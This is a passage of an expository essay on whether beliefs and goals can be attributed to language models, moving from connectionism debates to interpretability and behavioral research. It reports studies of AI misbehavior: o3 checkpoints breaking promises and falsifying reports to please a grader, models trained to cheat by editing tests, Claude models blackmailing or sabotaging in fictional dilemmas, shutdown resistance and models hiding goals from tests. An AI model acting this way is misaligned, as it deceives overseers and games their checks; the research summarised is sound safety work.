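Some critics reply that Network A does have a separate state for each sentence, and that this state might be the belief. When the network receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people hold many beliefs at once and keep them for a long time. Most people who know that kangaroos are marsupials, for example, have believed it for years, usually without thinking about it. An activation pattern, however, exists only while the network is processing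 the corresponding sentence, and the network can have only one pattern at a time.

Other critics proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agree that these dispositions last but deny that they are separate. The same weights underlie all of them, so we couldn't say that the disposition for the belief about the hotel was active in an inference while the one for the belief about the train was idle.

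Ramsey and colleagues have less to say against a third suggestion, that the network stores its sentences separately in some way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory so that an observer could hardly locate it, yet someone who understood the system well enough could erase that sentence and no other. They concede that they can't rule out a hidden code of this kind in their networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They think it is up to the critics to show that such a code is likely.

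Language models provide the critics with more evidence. The activations at one position in a text are thousands of numbers instead of four, and one pattern can contain many features at once. In Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment, features for Dallas, Texas and "capital" were all active while the model completed one sentence. This is some evidence that the code is more orderly than it appears from the weights. But those features represent a city, a state and a kind of answer, not whole statements. The closest thing to a belief that Dallas is in Texas is the link by which the Dallas features activate the Texas ones, and the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the same link whenever it relies on that fact. Propositional modularity also requires that someone could remove the fact without changing the others, which researchers can test by editing a model.

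### Whether a cause needs its own part

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, restates the argument of Ramsey and colleagues in four steps:

1. The network has no separate parts that represent individual statements.
2. Therefore, the representation of a particular statement can't plausibly play a causal role in what the network computes.
3. Folk psychology implies that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
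4. Therefore, if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, folk psychology is false.

She accepts the first step for many networks but argues that the second doesn't follow, because a representation spread over many units can still have effects. She compares it to the gene for sickle cell anemia. Biochemists may have no law about the complicated structure that makes up the gene, and may see nothing special about it, but geneticists can still truthfully say that the gene causes the disease. She also cites a very simple network in which researchers could add or delete a single representation, even though the network stored it across many units. If that is possible, a belief can have its own distinct effects even if it isn't stored in a separate part of the network.

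Egan's reply shows that a widely spread belief could be a cause, but not how to tell which belief was the cause in a given case. Under a test proposed by Clark, which Stich describes and criticizes in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur.

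Stich objects that Clark's test fails when either of two beliefs could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because he believed that the train was out of service. Without that belief, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train didn't cause the inference. Stich thinks such cases are common.

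This is a practical problem when researchers remove a component from a language model, because another route may produce the same answer. Replacing a component can reveal more. In the Dallas experiment, the switch to "Sacramento" showed that the more direct route could not keep the answer at "Austin" by itself once the Texas features were replaced. For that one prompt, a question much like the one about Clouseau made sense and had at least a partial answer.

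### Belief as a description of the whole system

In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark questions whether common sense makes any claim about separate inner states. We use sentences to describe people's beliefs, but we also use them to describe rocks and recipes, without supposing that those contain sentences. He thinks that attributing a belief describes a whole person's skills and knowledge, which may depend on many scattered processes. If someone believes that a film starts at 11 when it starts at 10, we can predict that they will be late, however their brain stores the time. Clark compares belief talk to a thermometer, which is not faulty just because it can't identify the illness causing a fever.

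Churchland considers this kind of defense too easy, because someone could have defended alchemy, or the theory that the planets sit on crystal spheres, by saying that it was only meant to describe a few large-scale regularities. Clark replies that discoveries about the inside of a system could still show that it has no beliefs. We assume, for example, that people's actions draw on stored information about their past. If someone turned out to be a giant lookup table, that assumption would be false, and we might reasonably stop attributing beliefs to them. Discovering that a brain doesn't store sentences would not give us a reason to stop. Clark expects science to add to our understanding of belief instead of abolishing it, and calls this prospect "augmentative materialism".

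It is hard to say which inner discoveries should count without adding new requirements for belief. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) reviews a book in which Clark adds two. To grasp a concept, a being must be able to judge that it has misapplied the concept in the past, and it must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich doubts that his cat could meet the first requirement, yet his family firmly believes that the cat has beliefs. Under the second, nobody could say whether a chatbot believes anything without first settling whether it is conscious.

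Stich also complains more generally that philosophers on all sides, himself included, have made claims about what ordinary people mean by "belief" without doing any research. The argument about Networks A and B depends on one such claim, that people assume propositional modularity. If they don't, networks that lack it give no reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

### Would a false theory mean that beliefs don't exist?

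In *Do True Believers Exist?*, written the year after his paper with Ramsey and Garon, Stich had come to doubt that eliminativism was a definite claim. Even if folk psychology is seriously wrong about beliefs, we can't conclude that there are no beliefs without knowing when a word from a false theory still refers to something.

On one account, a word such as "belief" refers only to things that fit almost everything the theory says about them. Simple versions of this account make elimination far too easy. If a few mistakes about beliefs showed that beliefs don't exist, mistakes in our current theories would probably show that nothing else we believe in exists either. On another account, the word refers to whatever people originally introduced it for, however wrong they were about it. This makes elimination too hard, since we could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

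Ramsey and colleagues had hoped for an intermediate account of reference. Stich came to think that no account is correct when a theory is badly wrong, because our intuitions then don't settle what its words refer to. If so, the claim that beliefs don't exist may be neither true nor false. We could still ask how much of folk psychology is mistaken and whether another vocabulary predicts behavior better, and these questions are more useful to someone trying to predict a chatbot.

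### "It only predicts the next token"

Arguments against using mental vocabulary for language models are usually much shorter. People say that a model only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices, the large tables of numbers that hold its weights. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) sort such arguments into four kinds, by premise and conclusion. The premise is about either how developers trained the model or how it works. The conclusion is either that we don't need a mental explanation (a superfluity argument) or that a mental explanation couldn't be correct (an exclusion argument).

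| | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Models describe conscious experiences because their training text contains such descriptions, so we needn't suppose that they have any. | Models can't understand language, because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. |
| Mechanism | What looks like assertion is next-token prediction, so we needn't suppose that models have beliefs. | Models can't feel pain, because multiplying matrices is a disembodied process and pain requires a body. |

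Exclusion arguments need a strong premise about what a mental state requires. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body. They also think a model may well learn to represent what people intend as it learns to predict what they write, a possibility that would be hard to disprove.

A superfluity argument succeeds only if the mental and nonmental explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the nonmental explanation is better.

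Grzankowski and colleagues think that the usual arguments don't show that a mechanistic explanation rules out a psychological one. Most people accept that a person's action can have both a psychological explanation and a neurological one. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out belief has to explain why the firing of neurons doesn't. Training on next-token prediction doesn't rule out reasoning either. One way to predict the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is to draw the right inference. The training objective doesn't settle whether a given model draws the inference or has memorized the sentence.

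The nonmental explanation's main advantage on the second test is that it assumes less. But simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that these are not. Every possible output of a language model comes from next-token prediction and matrix multiplication, so explanations that cite only these processes fit whatever the model does, "while predicting nothing". Their contrasting example is the Sally-Anne task, in which Anne moves an object while Sally is away and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. If we explain a model's success by its ability to keep track of what other people believe, we must also expect it to succeed on other tasks that require that ability.

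A skeptic might say that because a model predicts the next token, we can expect it to fail if someone changes the details of the task. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this expectation comes from a further hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns. A model that could keep track of people's beliefs would also be predicting tokens.

This criticism is convincing for explanations that apply equally to every output, but not for more specific ones. Grzankowski and colleagues offer two of these themselves. They explain that language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as letters. This explanation implies similar trouble with the letters of other words. They also discuss an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is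 my son!" Models reliably gave the standard answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother, even when users changed the story so that the mother had died. Someone who knew how often the original riddle appears in training text could have predicted that error. The criticism also doesn't apply to accounts of a particular computation, such as the Dallas graph, which can be used to make definite predictions about what happens when researchers change a feature.

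Even a good mechanistic explanation of a specific behavior may not compete with a mental one. Grzankowski and colleagues liken models' trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" to a limit on perception, and we don't conclude that people have no beliefs because they can't read small print. But an explanation in terms of superficial pattern matching does compete with the claim that a model can keep track of other people's beliefs, because the two lead us to expect different results when the task changes. Specific mechanistic findings can therefore give us reason to reject particular mental attributions without showing that all mental vocabulary is unnecessary.

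### Marr's levels

Shevlin, who co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, develops the point about competing explanations further in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), using Marr's three levels of goal, algorithm and implementation. When people sense temperature, the goal is to detect when the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The algorithm compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and the implementation consists of nerves running from the skin to the brain. An account of the nerves doesn't make the account of the goal unnecessary. In the same way, Shevlin argues, describing a language model as multiplying matrices or predicting tokens has little bearing on whether a psychological description also applies.

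Marr's levels are a reply to the argument that a complete lower-level description leaves no room for mental vocabulary, but they don't show that a psychological description applies. Shevlin notes that none of the three levels is about beliefs or sensations. We can describe a pocket calculator at all three without attributing any beliefs to it. The case for using mental vocabulary has to rest on something else, such as its success in prediction.

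Shevlin finds one kind of redundancy argument more threatening. Models often talk about their own feelings, but they are trained on human writing full of such talk, so they would produce it whether or not they felt anything. This rival explanation describes how the talk originated rather than describing the same process at a lower level. It doesn't apply to people in the same way, because they learn such concepts through long experience of the world and of one another. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise accept that, when a model reports conscious experience, the explanation from training plausibly competes with the explanation that the model has the experience. The argument gives us reason to distrust what models say about their inner states, but it has less force against beliefs we attribute to a model based on everything else it does.

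### Shallow and deep mental concepts

Shevlin also distinguishes deep mental concepts, which apply only to systems that work in a particular way, from shallow ones, which apply largely regardless of how a system works. His example of a deep concept is mental imagery. People with aphantasia report having little or no mental imagery, but they can do many tasks that others do by picturing things, such as judging whether two objects are the same shape rotated. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery, because the concept includes something about how the mind gets to the answer. Nausea is deep too, since it involves particular bodily processes, so a model's report of feeling sick would probably be false. Shevlin suggests that belief and desire are fairly shallow.

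Shevlin considers the objection that the dispute over mental vocabulary is only about words. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that airplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and engineers learn nothing from the difference. Shevlin largely agrees, but he thinks people who ask whether a chatbot understands them want an answer in those terms, which a technical report on its architecture wouldn't give them.

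The dispute over Network A was partly about how deep the concept of belief is. If propositional modularity is part of what we mean by "belief", the concept is deeper than Shevlin suggests. Researchers could then find something inside a model that shows it has no beliefs, even if its behavior were perfectly consistent. If Clark is right that we use the word to describe a whole system's skills, the concept is shallow and few such findings would matter. Stich's proposal to study how people use the word applies here too.

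### The strongest case for replacement

Findings from mechanistic research could support replacement better than the claim that a model "only predicts the next token." Researchers might discover, for example, that what we call a model's belief that a file is safe to delete is really several unrelated states. One determines what the model says when asked about the file, another whether it deletes the file, and a third what it writes in a summary afterward. Someone who said the model believed the file was safe would expect its words and actions to agree, but researchers who could read the separate states would know when to expect disagreement.

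An explanation of this kind would pass both tests that Grzankowski and colleagues set. It would compete with the belief attribution because the two make different predictions, and it would be better because its predictions would be right more often. It would also meet Ramsey and colleagues' condition for a radical change of theory, since none of the separate states would be a plausible candidate for the belief. Clark couldn't reply that belief talk describes the system's overall skills, because the mismatch between words and actions would show that the model lacked those skills.

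But this argument requires the mismatch between a model's words and actions to be common. If the two agreed 99% of the time, researchers might use the separate states to explain the model's occasional lapses, much as psychologists explain people's lapses without denying that they have beliefs. If they agreed only half the time, on many different subjects, talking about beliefs would be of little use even to people who couldn't see inside the model. Between these extremes, researchers with access to the model's activations might stop using the word "belief" in their explanations, while ordinary users, who see only its words and actions, kept using it because it still gave them better predictions than anything else they had.

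## Behavioral experiments: what attributed beliefs and goals predict

Experimenters can test a claim about what a model believes or wants from its words and actions alone, even though one action fits many combinations of belief and desire. A coding model that honestly reports its failures may want to be honest, or it may want a high score and believe that honesty earns one. Both explanations predict the same behavior until the model's belief about scoring changes. An experimenter who can change that belief, and little else, can therefore learn something about what the model wants.

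### Changing a belief to find a goal

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports an experiment of this kind from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The experiment concerns reinforcement learning in which an automated grader's scores serve as the reward. A model can succeed in this training by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

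Some models show this tendency openly. In one transcript the researchers selected, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and answers "4". In another transcript, a model decides to side with the user because it thinks graders will reward that. Such reasoning is a poor basis for measurement, though, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. If the prompt states the grader's wishes, a capable model may also recognize the test.

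Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described a fictional world in which the grader had a certain preference. The documents never showed an AI system acting on the preference, because the model might then have copied that behavior.

Instilling one belief was not enough to show why a model changed its behavior. A model that learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, may start using them to please the grader or because it has inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. *Measuring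 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that the documents might just make comprehensions come to mind more easily.

The solution was to set two parties against each other:

1. Teach one copy of the model that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops.
2. Teach another copy that the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
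3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without telling them which style to use.
4. Take the share of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions and subtract the second copy's share.

The result is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. A general preference for comprehensions raises both shares, so it largely cancels out. A result near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may care about neither party, care about both equally or fail to recall the documents.

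The inference relies on Stalnaker's link between belief and desire: the experimenter sets the belief and uses the behavior to work out the desire.

### What happened to o3 during training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't directly describe the o3 that the public used. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested a preference for single or double quotation marks and a choice between two ways of handling errors. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions.

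Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against European law. This is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to any authority. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and mixed on the other two.

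After testing coding style, Højmark and colleagues tested honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

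| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the change in its behavior came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

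The honesty result has some of the force of an advance prediction. Højmark and colleagues expected the late checkpoint to show the larger gap because of their coding-style results, and quotation marks have no obvious connection with broken promises. A rival explanation from the design stance is that training simply strengthened a habit of finishing tasks. That would predict many broken promises whatever the model believed about the grader, which is hard to reconcile with the 9% figure.

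It is less clear that the model weighs the grader's wishes against other people's and prefers the grader's. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the grader likes single quotation marks but not that the leadership likes double ones, so it isn't choosing between the two. Later checkpoints may think about graders more often, and so recall documents about them more readily. In another transcript, the model does recall that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, and breaks its promise anyway. The researchers chose both transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often each behavior occurs. The researchers also tested several other explanations for the trend, including that longer reasoning gives later checkpoints more chances to remember, and found none that adequately accounted for it.

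### Checking the measurement on known cases

This kind of measurement needs testing on models whose goals are already known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On the three other tests, it was also right for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think that version had learned its goal least well, and they note that the original model already favored the grader.

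They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the cheating version of Kimi had absorbed its training less deeply. None of the documents mentioned cheating on tests, so the rise suggests the models had learned something broader than how to edit tests.

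Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, so if the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, the cause might be a poor recipe. The o3 trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on millions of words of fiction may also change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers did not broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated prompts.

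### Do stated preferences predict choices?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report when asked, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with its decisions in detailed scenarios. For example, a model first says whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then decides what to do as the controller of a runaway trolley.

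The main criticism in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is that the trolley scenario is also hypothetical. In its experiments, 20 models from ten companies had to begin the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. In the others, it chose between two questions to answer or two professional assignments.

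The models showed some strong preferences. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly every model's favorite questions were those the researchers had written to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write about anything.

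To measure how strong these preferences were, Wang and colleagues gave each option a score on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. If one option's score is *d* points higher than another's, the model should choose it with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

The most and least popular types of question typically differed by more than 600 points, so a model would choose the favorite about 97% of the time. A question scored 310 points lower if its honest answer would be unwelcome, so a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven. Rankings of question types were also similar across models, with a typical correlation of 0.79. Someone who knew how several models had chosen could therefore make a reasonable guess about a model they had never used. The correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for professional assignments.

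More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cyclic ones, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But several models were strongly influenced by which option came first. Wang and colleagues removed this effect from their scores, which is appropriate for measuring a preference, but predicting an actual choice requires including it.

They argue that many of these preferences have no obvious source in training, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If so, attributing beliefs and desires to a model can predict behavior that a prediction based on its training would miss. But their most striking example, a preference for questions modeled on the model's own free writing, may have a simpler explanation. A model would show the same preference if it picked the question whose answer it was already most likely to write.

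*Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that measured preferences also depend on whether models may decline to choose. Allowing neutral answers in the general questions removes weak preferences, and the remaining ones match forced choices in detailed scenarios much better. But when the scenarios allow neutral answers, many models keep answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation with their stated preferences falls to about zero or below. Forced choices may therefore make a nearly indifferent model appear to have a preference. This is a serious problem for small differences in Wang and colleagues' scores, but indifference can't easily explain a choice that a model makes 97% of the time.

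Evidence from other settings is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Buchanan and Foster in which every model avoided risk in economic decisions, but to very different degrees. They also cite an attempt by Zhou and Ackerman to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work, which had no reliable effect. This failure is relevant to Lederman and Mahowald's example of the coffee buyer, because we usually expect someone who wants coffee to make some effort to get it, as well as to choose it over tea. The choices in these experiments support predictions about what a model will pick, but not yet the stronger predictions about what it will work for.

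### Does a trained character carry over to new situations?

Developers also try to make models predictable by giving them a character. If training has made a model honest and considerate, people should be able to predict its behavior in situations its developers never thought of.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this at Anthropic after earlier Claude models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. Each dilemma gives a model working as an agent a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging a rival's research. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

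The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced an equally large improvement. The quality of the advice mattered, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

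The training on advice also did best on a broader set of automated tests, where the training on near-copies of the dilemmas improved behavior little. The same had happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Someone who had seen only the blackmail results would have wrongly credited Sonnet 4.5 with the same good character as Opus 4.5.

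Stories and documents about the constitution also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Someone who attributed a general character to the model would predict this kind of result, but someone who attributed a list of learned responses to it would not. But Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and good results on their tests can't rule out misbehavior elsewhere.

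A description of Claude's character predicts a model's behavior only to the extent that the model is acting as Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this difference.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, he said that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carried over and some didn't. It suggests that a developer's description of a model's character is a weak basis for prediction until someone has tested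 the description in situations unlike those used in training.

### The case for studying behavior first

Friedman and Duede center their argument in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* on such testing. They think researchers should learn how a model behaves in many contexts before they look for beliefs or desires inside it. They follow a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues, who made the same argument about research on brain circuits. Krakauer's group doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Biologists need to see birds flapping their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute to flight.

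A second example concerns fish that find objects in the dark by producing electric fields. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realized only after watching the fish hunt that signals of this kind come mainly from other fish, while prey produces much more localized ones. When they applied localized signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

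For language models, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the wording and purpose of the prompts, the tools the model can use and how much earlier conversation it can see. Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues in which models answered questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted significantly. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn that an agent can also move away from its original objective over time, and that this "goal drift" can be gradual and hard to notice. An attribution that is accurate at the start of a long session may therefore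 be inaccurate by the end.

Friedman and Duede also borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would almost certainly have failed the test if it were false. The blackmail test is not a severe test of good character, because a model with narrow training can pass it. The two-copy experiment is a fairly severe test of whether a model follows the grader, since a model that followed users would have given the opposite result.

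This approach makes progress slowly. Friedman and Duede accept that behavior in one context may not hold in another, and they think modest conclusions are appropriate for a technology with such high stakes.

### When different goals predict the same behavior

A test that clearly distinguishes one pair of hypotheses may not distinguish another pair at all. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only as a means to something else, such as preventing developers from modifying it. Either model would follow the grader in all their experiments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as a desire for high reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. Similarly, a model that resists being shut down in an experiment could be acting on a desire to survive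 or a desire to finish the task.

Observing more behavior can sometimes help researchers choose between attributions that fit the existing evidence equally well. In Friedman and Duede's example, researchers might distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for practical purposes by changing what is at stake. Similarly, a model that seeks the grader's approval as a means to something else has no reason to keep seeking it once the grader can no longer affect what the model cares about, while a model that values approval for its own sake might continue.

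To run that test, researchers would have to convince a model that the grader had lost its influence. A capable model might suspect a trick and continue to act as if the grader mattered. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether their method will keep working, because a model that notices an implanted belief could suppress the behavior that would reveal its goal.

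## Behavior predicted from training and input format

Someone who knows a language model's training objective, its training text and how it converts text into numbers can predict some of its mistakes from the design stance, without experimenting on its goals or examining its internals. These mistakes help to compare the approaches, because anyone who attributes beliefs to a model generally expects it to answer correctly when it has the knowledge to do so.

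### Counting letters

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

Someone reasoning from the models' beliefs and desires would have expected the answer 1, because a model that knows a word's spelling, can count to three and wants to help ought to count the letters correctly. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that the models receive as single tokens, and both got more than 99% right.

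From the design stance, we should instead expect a model to make mistakes when it answers at once, and fewer when it first writes the word out letter by letter. As with "strawberry", the input consists of tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's models receive "DEEPSEEK" as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and have to recall the spelling of each token from training. Writing the word out makes each letter its own token. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, did this and correctly counted one D.

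People mostly offered this explanation after noticing the mistakes. To apply it to a new word, they need to know how the particular model divides text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini and Grok split it into five. Even then, the tokens don't determine which wrong answer a model will give. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families had accuracy close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

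The leading models have largely stopped failing in this way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as something models did "until recently".

### Embers of autoregression

McCoy and colleagues made their predictions before testing them, using a method from biology, where researchers predict an animal's abilities from the problems its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them months later, so we would expect them to have better spatial memory than related birds that store less, and experiments confirm this. In the first phase of training, language models have to predict the next word in text from the internet, a task called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the task is common in that text and when the correct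 answer is a probable piece of text. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

The second prediction is surprising, because they applied it to tasks with only one correct answer. In a shift cipher, for instance, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along in the alphabet. The reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

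Only one sentence could have produced a given coded message, so the first factor on the right should determine the answer by itself. But a neural network estimates that factor imperfectly and gives other sentences some probability, so the second factor can change the answer. Suppose the network's estimate of the first factor is ten times higher for the right sentence than for a wrong one, but the wrong one is a hundred times more common in ordinary text. The product of the two factors is then ten times higher for the wrong sentence.

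GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when decoding a message written with a rare shift of 12 letters. The original sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence perfectly when the shift was 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To make less probable sentences, they replaced words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens, and then shuffled the result to make sentences that were less probable still. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

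| Task | What varied | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-letter shift cipher | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common or rare version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a 13-letter shift cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

Attributing beliefs would not have led anyone to expect these differences. When a person decodes one message correctly, we assume they know the method and can decode any other message. Someone who credited GPT-4 with the same knowledge might have expected a few careless mistakes, but not four times as many correct answers when the hidden sentence was ordinary.

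The results also counter the objection by Grzankowski and colleagues that people apply explanations from training only in retrospect. McCoy and colleagues used the training objective and facts about which texts are common to make predictions that could have failed. They predicted only that one case would be harder than another, not how accurate a model would be or that it couldn't do a task.

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. It was much better than earlier models at the rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. On some tasks, the common and rare versions now differed mainly in how much reasoning o1 used. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from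 the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but the second version took far more tokens. The gap in accuracy returned when the researchers made a sorting task harder by using lists in which every word began with "i". o1 was better at sorting these lists into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

The strongest models of 2026 probably make too few mistakes on these tasks to show much of a pattern. On harder tasks, models still do better with common text. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), models restored 30.2% of frequent scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but only 9.9% of rare ones. Frequency explained only part of the difference in difficulty, since the scrambling method also mattered.

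### The reversal curse

If a model learns in training that Alice's husband is Bob, it may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2024 and called it the reversal curse. It complicates belief attribution, because anyone who believes that Alice's husband is Bob and understands the word "husband" ought to believe that Bob's wife is Alice.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse more carefully. A model is trained on a fact of the form *A R B*, where *R* is a relation such as "has as husband", and is then asked for *A* given *B* and the inverse relation, "has as wife". The usual summary, that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A", can mislead because "B is A" doesn't always follow. For example, a dog is an animal, but an animal needn't be a dog.

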